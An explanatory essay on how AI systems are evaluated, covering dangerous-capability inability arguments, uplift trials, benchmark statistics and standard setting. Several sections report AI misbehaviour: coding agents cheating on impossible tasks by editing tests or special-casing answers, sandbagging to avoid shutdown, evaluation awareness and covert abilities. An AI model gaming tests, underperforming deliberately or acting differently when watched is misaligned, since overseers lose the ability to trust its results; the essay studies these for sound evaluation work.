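Beginners trying to rob a bank vault might have an 80% chance of getting into the building, a 2% chance of opening the vault and a 50% chance of getting away, so the robbery would succeed 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.8% of the time. An AI system that made the first and last steps certain but didn't help with the vault would raise this only to 2%, while one that only raised the chance of opening the vault to 50% would raise it to 20%.

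The testers should therefore concentrate on the vault. If failing to open it is a minimal cut set by itself, a system that can't help there can't help much overall. But the same failed test can go with very different risks:

| What is true outside the test | Chance of success if the system makes the other steps certain |
|---|---|
| The robbers must open the vault themselves | 2% |
| They also have a 30% chance of taking the money from a van before it reaches the vault | 31% |
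| They recruit a locksmith who can open the vault 90% of the time | 90% |
| The system opens the vault half the time with tools that the testers didn't give it | about 50% |

In the second row, the robbers can bypass the step, and in the third, a person supplies the missing skill. The fourth row is under-elicitation, where the testers didn't draw out everything the system could do. Better tests of the system can fix under-elicitation, but for the other two problems the testers need to know about the robbery itself, including the vans and locksmiths the robbers could use.

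*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind looked for such steps in real cyberattacks. The researchers examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, along with records of other incidents, and chose seven common types of attack, such as phishing. They then found the bottlenecks using detailed reconstructions of past breaches and a study in which experts estimated the relative cost of each stage.

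The researchers ask how much AI reduces the resources needed for a stage of an attack, rather than whether it makes the stage possible. This helps with the locksmith problem, because a skilled team can already carry out these attacks, and the danger is that AI reduces the resources needed for the slow or scarce part enough for many more people to do it.

Rodriguez and colleagues then chose 50 unpublished challenges that tested the bottleneck skills. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of them. It succeeded 40% of the time on tasks such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough.

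That was probably right, though success rates alone don't measure how much time or money an attacker would save. The model could also issue only 30 commands per challenge, and many of its failures came from simple mistakes in typing them. The researchers tried two harnesses, but an attacker with a better one might have avoided some of those mistakes.

The 2025 result is now out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model has stronger cyber abilities than any the company had released before. Anthropic therefore relies on safeguards that block dangerous requests to Fable, the version for general use. Once a system can do something harmful, the developer has to argue that safeguards will stop it or that the system won't do it even without them.

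### Did the testers try hard enough?

Goemans and colleagues distinguish ordinary under-elicitation from sandbagging, in which a system deliberately underperforms, perhaps to avoid being shut down. Against the ordinary kind, testers can keep improving the prompts, tools and surrounding software until further work stops helping. They can also train the system further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. This may bring out an ability the system is hiding, but it isn't guaranteed to, especially if the examples are poor.

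Refusals cause a similar problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as wrong answers. Anthropic ran several of its biology tests on an earlier snapshot of Mythos 5.1 without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, but even that snapshot occasionally refused.

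A system that sandbags strategically must first suspect that it is in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits of Claude Mythos 5.2's behavior. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how the model's behavior changed. Given the 43% figure, testers can't assume the model is unaware that it is being tested. The figure isn't evidence of sandbagging, though, because the audits didn't test dangerous abilities.

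Even a well-run test may include too few attempts. If a system fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Bringing that limit down to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Even an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Testing the system alone can't show what a person could do with its help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested 153 people with little lab experience in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

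Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. The difference was not significant.

AI may still have made a difference. The researchers designed the trial expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few people finishing, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

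Other results slightly favoured the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They fitted this model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that a huge effect was unlikely.

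The trial is good evidence against assuming that a model with a high score on a written biology test will be very useful to a beginner in a laboratory. By mid-2025, models were already outscoring experts on some of those tests. But the models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

Some of this may have happened because participants didn't get as much help from the models as they could have. They had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practised users might have done better, although the trial's heaviest users weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells.

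The trial doesn't show how much later models would help. Even GPT-5 became available to the participants only in the last two weeks or so. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make the whole project look easier than it is. The beginners' lack of skill could make it look harder than it would be for a trained team.

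### How one developer uses these tests

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed it, partly because it already treated earlier models that way. The model scored 0.58 on one virology test, where experts averaged 0.22. Given the results of Hong and colleagues' trial, such a score doesn't prove that the model would be much help in a laboratory. But it is a good reason to stop relying on the argument that the model is incapable of helping and to add safeguards, as Anthropic has done.

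The higher threshold concerns new weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. This threshold is based on a model of the task in which scarce expertise is the main bottleneck. ConductAtlas, in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, notes that an earlier version referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification.

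Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short of this threshold. In exercises where experts tried to plan harmful projects with the model, none rated its help as equal to a world-leading specialist's. The biologists' median rating was 2 out of 4. Two of the chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but another gave it zero. With disagreement that wide, the choice of experts could easily affect the result.

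By contrast, in another exercise, five teams used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included a plant disease specialist, and the others had more general biologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and one general team beat a specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model can supply some expertise that used to be scarce, though the specialists weren't necessarily world leaders and five teams is a tiny sample.

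Anthropic gave more weight to the model's weaknesses, such as unoriginal ideas, poor judgment and errors that only an expert would notice. It admits some uncertainty, and it restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities anyway. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the November release also has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and that Mythos is available to approved organizations.

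Inability arguments also appear in discussions of whether a model might act against its developer. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. The report lists as a limitation that they may be better at this than Anthropic believes. By September, Anthropic had found somewhat stronger covert abilities in Mythos 5.1 than in its earlier models, though it didn't think they raised the risk.

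### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses deliberately unsolvable test items to measure how often coding agents exploit the tests that are supposed to check their work. People sometimes write unsolvable items by accident, as the Apple researchers did with their river puzzle.

Suppose the instructions ask for a function that doubles a number. An ordinary test checks that it turns 2 into 4. Zhong and colleagues make the task impossible in one of two ways:

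- **One-off.** Change the test so that it expects 5.
- **Conflicting.** Keep the test that expects 4, and add another that expects 5 for the same input.

The testers tell agents to follow the instructions when the tests disagree with them and not to modify the tests. An honest agent should therefore fail, preferably while pointing out the conflict. An agent that passes must have broken the rules, perhaps by editing the test or by writing a function that gives the wrong answer the test expects for 2 and the right answer for everything else.

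The researchers altered tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, which has short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which has bugs from real software projects. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting tasks, its rate depended heavily on the instructions:

| Source of the conflicting tasks | Conditions | GPT-5's cheating rate |
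|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Loose instructions | 92% |
| LiveCodeBench | Strict instructions | 1% |
| SWE-bench | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench | Strict instructions | 54% |
| SWE-bench | Strict instructions, and a way to stop and ask for a person | 9% |

The loosest instructions told models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which was contradictory, so a model that cheated was still obeying half of the request. The contradiction can't explain all the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers left out the instruction to pass the tests.

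The last row is especially useful to anyone deploying an agent. GPT-5 seems to have cheated in many cases because it had no accepted way to give up. Giving Claude Opus 4.1 a way to give up reduced its cheating much less than it reduced GPT-5's.

### Newer results

Newer Claude models still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three of them on the LiveCodeBench version in November. Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%.

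Sonnet passed 43% of the one-off tasks and none of the conflicting ones, a difference that its average doesn't show. The results differ because an agent can satisfy one wrong test by adding a special case to its code, but no single special case can produce both 4 and 5 from the same input. To pass a conflicting task, an agent has to do something more elaborate, such as editing the tests or making the function behave differently the second time it runs.

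In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Its cheating rate on the LiveCodeBench version of the benchmark then rose from 3% to 38%, which suggests that the benchmark measures a real tendency.

They also found that the tendency to cheat varied by task. Before that training, they had taught some copies of the model a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation. Those copies cheated less than the original on short written tasks, but about as often on the SWE-bench version of ImpossibleBench. A low cheating rate on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another.

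Researchers can also build tasks that have both an honest solution and a planted shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which uses machine-learning tasks, seven agents took the shortcut between 20.8% and 76.1% of the time. Such tests are closer to everyday work, where most tasks are possible. But a success no longer proves cheating, so judges have to examine each solution. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, also found that cheating is still common among leading models.

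The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they did overall, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. In Ghosh's results, Sonnet cheated far more than the stronger Opus. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no clear trend with capability in its evaluation and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

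### Why the two tests need different task models

For an inability test, the developer needs a model of the whole harmful project. The model has to show that a system which fails at one step can't contribute much to the rest, even with other people's help. Such a model is always somewhat uncertain, because an attacker may think of a route that the testers didn't.

For an impossible task, the builder only needs to show that no honest solution can pass, which is much easier. If the instructions require 4 and the test requires 5, the builder can show this without knowing anything about the agent or the outside world. The main danger is a false pass, where an honest solution can still pass the altered test. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran both the original correct solution and an empty one against every altered set of tests. They removed the 8.8% of one-off tasks and 3.4% of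 conflicting tasks that either solution passed.

An agent's failure on an impossible task is only weak evidence that it is honest, even though passing a task that really is impossible strongly suggests cheating. The agent may have tried to cheat and failed, or it may be too weak to write working code at all. Running it on the original tasks helps rule out the second explanation. Sonnet 5.5 passed 29 of the 30 originals that Ghosh gave it, so its failures on the altered versions weren't due to general incompetence.

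Cheating also complicates tests of dangerous abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model cheated so much that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of the figures reliable. Counting every cheat as a failure can only lower such an estimate, which makes the model look less capable and therefore safer. But some of the cheating exploited bugs in the test environment, an ability that a developer worried about cyberattacks would want to know about.

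## How does a benchmark built to be passed differ?

A bank deciding whether to release a customer-service assistant needs a qualifying benchmark, and an engineer trying to improve the same assistant needs a diagnostic one. The two differ in several ways:

| | Qualifying benchmark | Diagnostic benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether the system is good enough for a particular use | Find out what makes the system fail |
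| Choice of items | A random sample of what users will ask for | Items on which rival causes predict different results, with controls |
| Meaning of a pass | The failure rate in use is probably below the agreed limit | The suspected weakness is probably absent, or the items didn't trigger it |
| Meaning of a failure | One more failure to count towards the rate | Evidence for one cause over another |
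| After a repair | Draw a fresh sample and start counting again | Rerun the items and controls, try new variants, then look for the next weakness |

One set of items can't easily do both jobs, because the bank needs mostly ordinary requests and the engineer needs mostly awkward ones.

### Setting the pass mark

The bank might require 95 correct answers out of 100, but somebody has to choose that number. Organizations that examine people often use the Angoff method, which dates from 1971. Judges imagine a candidate who is barely good enough and estimate that candidate's chance of getting each question right. As Ricker explains, each judge's estimates add up to a total, and the average of the totals is the pass mark.

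Suppose three judges consider four requests from bank customers:

| Request | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a balance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Replace a lost card | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Query a fee | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Dispute a payment | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Total | 3.30 | 3.00 | 2.70 |

The pass mark is 3 out of 4. The closer the judges' totals are to one another, the more confident you can be about where the mark belongs.

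If the bank replaced the disputed payment with a second balance check, the pass mark would rise to about 3.4, although the judges would still have the same barely acceptable assistant in mind. *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods*, a teaching text, quotes the measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between the passing score, a point on the scale, and the performance standard, the level of performance that score represents. A developer who reports only that a system scored above 3 hasn't told a buyer what standard it met.

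The Angoff method is harder to apply to AI. Judges who have trained bank clerks can picture a barely competent one. But AI systems often fail at things people find easy, so the judges' estimates may be badly wrong for any real system.

The bank could instead start from the cost of mistakes, as Kaur (2026) suggests in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would cost 100 times as much as delaying a safe one, and that the bank initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. It should release the system only if the test results favor "safe" by at least 100 to 1.

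### Sampling from actual use

Whatever the pass mark, the test can show how often customers will meet a failure only if its requests resemble theirs. A program's operational profile is the set of inputs it receives and how often it receives each one. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, advise testers to choose test cases in proportion to this profile. If 60% of customers ask about their balance, about 60% of the test requests should be about balances. The testers record how long the program runs between failures, and keep testing until they are confident enough that the failure rate has reached its target.

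A strictly proportional test wastes time on near-identical cases. Musa and Ackerman therefore allow "testing compression", where testers leave out repetitions that are unlikely to cause new failures. The program then fails more often in testing than it will in use, so the testers must correct the result. In their example the compression factor was two, so they expected the failure rate in operation to be half the measured rate. If the true factor had been ten, their estimate would have been five times too high.

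The operational profile can be hard to determine. A bank has records of what people ask its human staff, but customers may ask an AI assistant different things, and they may change their habits once they learn what it can do.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the bank wants to be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than 1% of requests. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the assistant would get through n independent requests without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. The bank needs a run long enough to bring this down to 5%:

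0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The assistant must therefore handle 299 requests without a failure. For a limit of 0.1%, it must handle 2,995. Dividing 3 by the limit gives approximately these numbers.

This is a hard test even for a good system. An assistant that fails 0.5% of the time, half the rate the bank allows, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 requests without a failure. The bank could instead test 473 requests and allow one failure, which would support the same claim.

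One failure may even count in a system's favor. Suppose the bank is comparing a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5%, and it tests 520 requests. It should expect about five failures at the higher rate and two or three at the lower. By Kaur's formulas, a run with no failures favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and a run with one failure still favors it by about 7 to 1. The bank would need 915 requests without a failure to favor the lower rate by 100 to 1, as its costs might require.

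These figures assume that the trials are independent. Benchmark builders often write many versions of the same prompt, and a system that handles one will probably handle the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions in each group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 299 prompts count as about 88 independent ones. Kaur regards this as a rough guide.

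Testers also have to be clear about what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report that Claude 2 produced a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

The most important assumption is that the test resembles actual use. An assistant could pass 2,995 requests in English and fail every request in Welsh. Unless the bank knows how its customers' requests relate to the ones in the test, it can't use a perfect result to put a limit on the failure rate in use.

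Kaur checked the size of eight widely used safety test sets. Seven have at least 299 items, and the largest has 2,100. So even if their items were independent and perfectly representative, none could support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

### Can you correct for a set of hard cases?

Suppose the engineer has already tested the assistant on 100 requests of each of three kinds, and the bank would like to reuse the results:

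| Kind of request | Failures out of 100 | Share of customers' requests |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | 1 | 90% |
| Lost card | 4 | 9% |
| Disputed payment | 40 | 1% |

The assistant failed 45 of the 300 items, or 15%. If you weight each kind of item by how often customers ask for it, the estimated failure rate falls to 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 4% + 0.01 × 40% = 1.66%.

For this to work, the bank must know the true share of each kind of request, and the test must include every kind that customers make. The test items of each kind must also be typical of that kind, and in a diagnostic benchmark they usually aren't. If the engineer picked the 100 most confusing disputes on record, the 40% doesn't describe ordinary disputes, and weighting it by 1% doesn't fix that.

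Even with typical items, the estimate is imprecise for balance requests, which make up nine-tenths of customers' requests. One failure in 100 balance requests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%, so the overall rate could be above 4%. To narrow this down, the bank needs hundreds more balance requests, few of which would show the engineer a failure.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest a similar correction for safety tests. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in a large collection of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of prompts about self-harm (97.8%) and hateful or toxic prompts (95.1%). After the correction, the estimates are about 1 unrefused request per 100,000 for self-harm and about 7 for hateful or toxic content.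 But the refusal rates were measured on benchmark prompts, so the calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests about as often.

### Finding faults or measuring reliability

Software engineers have long argued about which kind of testing to do. "Debug testing" looks for failures where the tester expects them, while "operational testing" samples from the operational profile and waits for failures. Developers using the Cleanroom method generally did no debug testing. Boris Beizer, an expert on testing, attacked Cleanroom for leading to false confidence.

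Earlier theoretical studies mostly compared the two testing methods by how likely each was to find a failure. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) instead asked how reliable the program would be after its developers repaired everything the tests found.

In their model, fault i causes a failure in a fraction qᵢ of real uses, and a debug test triggers it with probability dᵢ. After T tests, the expected failure rate is the sum over all the faults of

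- qᵢ(1 − dᵢ)ᵀ with debug testing
- qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)ᵀ with operational testing.

In each case, the fault's contribution to the failure rate is multiplied by the chance that every test missed it. If there is only one fault, debug testing is better whenever d is larger than q, meaning the tester is better than chance at guessing where the fault is.

When a program has several faults, a tester can find many failures and still barely improve its reliability. In one example, a program has a large fault that affects 1% of uses and five small ones that affect 0.1% each, so it fails 1.5% of the time. To get this down to 1%, the developers must find either the large fault or all five small ones, and they can run six tests. The debug tester aims one test at each fault and has a 50% chance of triggering each small fault, but only a 1% chance of triggering the large one.

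| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding at least one fault | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Chance of reaching the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Average failure rate afterwards | 1.44% | 1.24% |

The debug tester nearly always finds a fault but is less likely to reach the target, because only one of its six tests can find the large fault, while all six operational tests can. Debug testing still leaves a lower failure rate on average, so the better choice depends on whether the developers care more about the average failure rate or about reaching the target.

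Whether debug testing or operational testing works better can also depend on how many tests are run. In another example, a program has one fault that affects 0.1% of uses and 19 that affect 0.01% each. The debug tester is good at finding the largest fault and very bad at finding the rest. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. But after 10,000 tests, it is 0.19% with debug testing and 0.07% with operational testing. Frankl and colleagues suggest combining different methods at different stages of a project.

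They assume that testers notice every failure and that every repair works without causing new failures. Both assumptions are optimistic for ordinary software and more so for a language model, since retraining it to fix one behavior can change others, as happened with BERT and passive sentences.

Frankl and colleagues don't think either method is always better at improving a program, but they say debug testing can't demonstrate how reliable the program has become. Developers still need a sample of actual use for that, and the sample would be impractically large for extremely reliable programs.

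### When the rare fault matters more

Frankl and colleagues judge a fault only by how often it causes failures. They point out that in practice some failures do far more damage than others, and suggest analyzing each level of severity separately.

Suppose the bank's assistant has two faults. Fault A makes it give the wrong opening hours for a branch in 1 in 100 requests, which costs the customer about $1 in wasted time. Fault B makes it send a payment to the wrong account in 1 in 100,000 requests, which costs $10,000.

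| | Failures per 100,000 requests | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault A | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |
| Fault B | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Repairing A cuts the failure rate from 1.001% to 0.001%. Repairing B instead cuts it only to 1%, a change nobody would notice in a test score. But B carries ten times the expected harm of A, so if the bank can repair only one before release, it should repair B.

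The bank's 299 random requests have a 95% chance of revealing A, but only a 0.3% chance of revealing B. The bank would need almost 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of revealing B. But an engineer who suspects that the assistant confuses customers with the same surname might trigger B in an afternoon.

Kaur's calculations show how many trials a targeted test can save. If a procedure makes 90% of unsafe systems misbehave but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single pass favors "acceptable" over "unsafe" by 9 to 1. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to favor a failure rate of 0.05% over one of 0.1% by the same ratio.

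The 90% figure has to be justified, though, and Kaur recommends measuring it on a system known to have the problem. Laboratories rarely report doing this. If the engineer's test finds nothing, that is evidence against confusion over surnames but not against other causes of misdirected payments.

### What reviewers found in existing benchmarks

On most safety benchmarks, faults A and B would count the same. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% used the proportion of passes or failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those had a stated, principled reason for their levels.

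They also found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance, and that 68% used single exchanges instead of longer conversations. They describe their counts as indications of trends because classifying the benchmarks required human judgment.

Fixed items and a simple pass or fail make sense for a builder who wants to diagnose one known weakness. But the resulting percentage is misleading when a developer cites it as the chance of harm in use. Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks specified which risks they covered, so a reader may not be able to tell what the percentage leaves out.

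They also built their own example, about conversations in which American teenagers discuss their mental health. For suicide attempts that caused injury, they estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5. Both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, so the difference comes from the estimated number of users. The researchers assumed that ChatGPT reached 59% of these teenagers and Claude 3%.

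That gives ChatGPT about 20 times the exposure but only 14 times the potential harm, so by the researchers' formula GPT-5.6 Sol had somewhat less potential for harm per conversation. The total is useful to a public health agency deciding where to act first, but not to a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

*BenchRisk* is an attempt to score benchmarks themselves by how safely people can base decisions on them. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways in which one could mislead its users, along with 196 precautions. A benchmark earns points for each precaution its builders have taken, on five scales from 0 to 100. These are some of the results:

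| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Average of all five scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI, private version | 52 | 76 | 61 |
| ARC-AGI, public version | 9 | 69 | 49 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 41 | 40 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 40 |

Longevity measures how well a benchmark is protected against losing its value over time, for example because developers train on its answers. Only the top two benchmarks scored above 28 for it. McGregor and colleagues think this is mostly because academic researchers publish their test data so that others can check and build on their work. They want research benchmarks to be secret only when meant to support decisions.

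The scores are experts' estimates of how much each precaution helps, not measurements of how often a benchmark has misled people. Five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, with moderate agreement. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that ranked first, shares an author with *BenchRisk*, which is a reason for some caution about its rank. Still, the gap between the private and public versions of ARC-AGI is easy to understand without relying on the exact scores.

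### The case for competition

ImageNet was very useful, even though it was a poor benchmark by these standards. Its photographs weren't a sample of any particular use, and researchers competed for years on the same public data. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that such benchmarks worked because they ranked models correctly even when their scores were poor predictors of performance elsewhere.

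Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, as on ImageNet. ImageNet rankings also carry over to many other datasets. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot, which matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But the accuracy figures don't carry over, even between similar datasets.

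This is good evidence for using competitive scores to choose between designs, which doesn't require a task model. It doesn't support using those scores to judge whether a design meets a pass mark. Suppose three assistants score 97%, 93% and 90% on a public benchmark, and 88%, 81% and 75% on the bank's own requests. The bank should still pick the first one, but none of them reaches 95% on the bank's requests.

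Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Their developers train them on different and largely unknown data, so a worse model may score higher because it was better prepared for the test. Many benchmarks now also combine numerous tasks into one ranking, which can depend on which other models are included.

Suppose models A and B are ranked on each of three tasks, and the model with the lowest total of ranks wins. A comes first on two tasks and B on the third, so A wins with 4 to B's 5. Then two weaker models join. They do worse than both A and B on the first two tasks but come between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. B now wins with 5 to A's 6, though neither model has changed.

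Planning researchers had found unstable rankings much earlier. In their study of eight assumptions behind comparisons of planners, Howe and Dahlman ranked 13 planners by how many problems they solved in randomly chosen subject areas, and repeated this ten times. With five areas at a time, one planner beat the other in all ten rankings for only 27% of pairs. With 30 areas, this rose to only 56%. Most of the other assumptions failed too. For example, newer versions of planners were usually faster but often didn't solve more problems. Time limits mattered less than people feared, since any limit above 15 minutes would have given much the same results.

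Image classifiers may have been a favorable case because they all did nearly the same task. A general-purpose language model is more like a planner that has to handle many subject areas, so a buyer has more reason to check that the ranking holds for the intended use.

### Training to the test

Howe and Dahlman also asked developers which problems they had used while building their planners. Eight of the nine planners they checked did significantly better on those problems than on the rest. Excluding timeouts, one solved 85% of its development problems and 26% of the others. Some of this gap may exist because developers prefer problems their planner can solve, but Howe and Dahlman reasonably took it as a warning that the choice of problems can determine the result of a comparison.

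Training to the test damages a diagnostic benchmark in a different way. Suppose a teacher uses 53 − 17 to find out which subtraction error a pupil makes, and then drills the pupil on that sum. The pupil soon writes 36, but the teacher can no longer tell whether the pupil has learned to borrow or has memorized the answer. A new item such as 72 − 38 would show which. A pupil who still takes the smaller digit from the larger would write 46, one who forgets to reduce the next column would write 44, and one who has learned to subtract would write 34.

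A benchmark builder can prepare for this by making many variants of each item and holding some back. Suppose the engineer with the password problem randomly divides the 50 password networks, giving the developers 30 and keeping 20 secret. The agent originally got into two of the 50. After more training, there are two quite different ways in which it could do well on the shared networks:

| | Shared networks entered (of 30) | Secret networks entered (of 20) | Likely explanation |
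|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | It loses the password |
| After training, first possibility | 29 | 1 | It has memorized the shared networks |
| After training, second possibility | 28 | 18 | It has learned to carry passwords |

The shared results alone would make the memorizing agent look slightly better.

The variants need to differ in ways that matter. Howe and Dahlman made ten versions of each of several hundred problems by shuffling the order of the definitions, without changing the logic. Every planner solved some versions of a problem and failed others, and the most sensitive planners did so on about 40% of the problems. Howe and Dahlman recommend shuffling partly to keep developers from accidentally fitting a planner to the test set. But shuffling wouldn't expose an agent that has learned where the engineer likes to hide passwords. To expose that, the engineer would have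 to hold back a whole type of network, such as one with the password in an email or a photograph.

To correct for unequal preparation, Hardt instead suggests training every model on the same practice data before testing it. This makes a ranking fairer, but on a diagnostic benchmark it would often remove the weakness the builder wants to study. The result can still be informative, as it was with BERT.

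Held-back items also become less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody leaks them. Suppose the developers make 20 versions of an agent, each of which can enter half of all such networks, and try them all on the 20 secret ones. There is about a 70% chance that at least one version will enter 14 or more by luck. If the developers keep that version and report its score, they will overstate its ability. *BenchRisk* lists unlimited test runs as a hazard for this reason, and AILuminate's builders restrict the number of runs.

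The engineer can't keep every item secret forever, because the developers need to see what went wrong to fix it. Once they have looked at a secret network, it belongs with the shared ones, and the engineer has to build a replacement.
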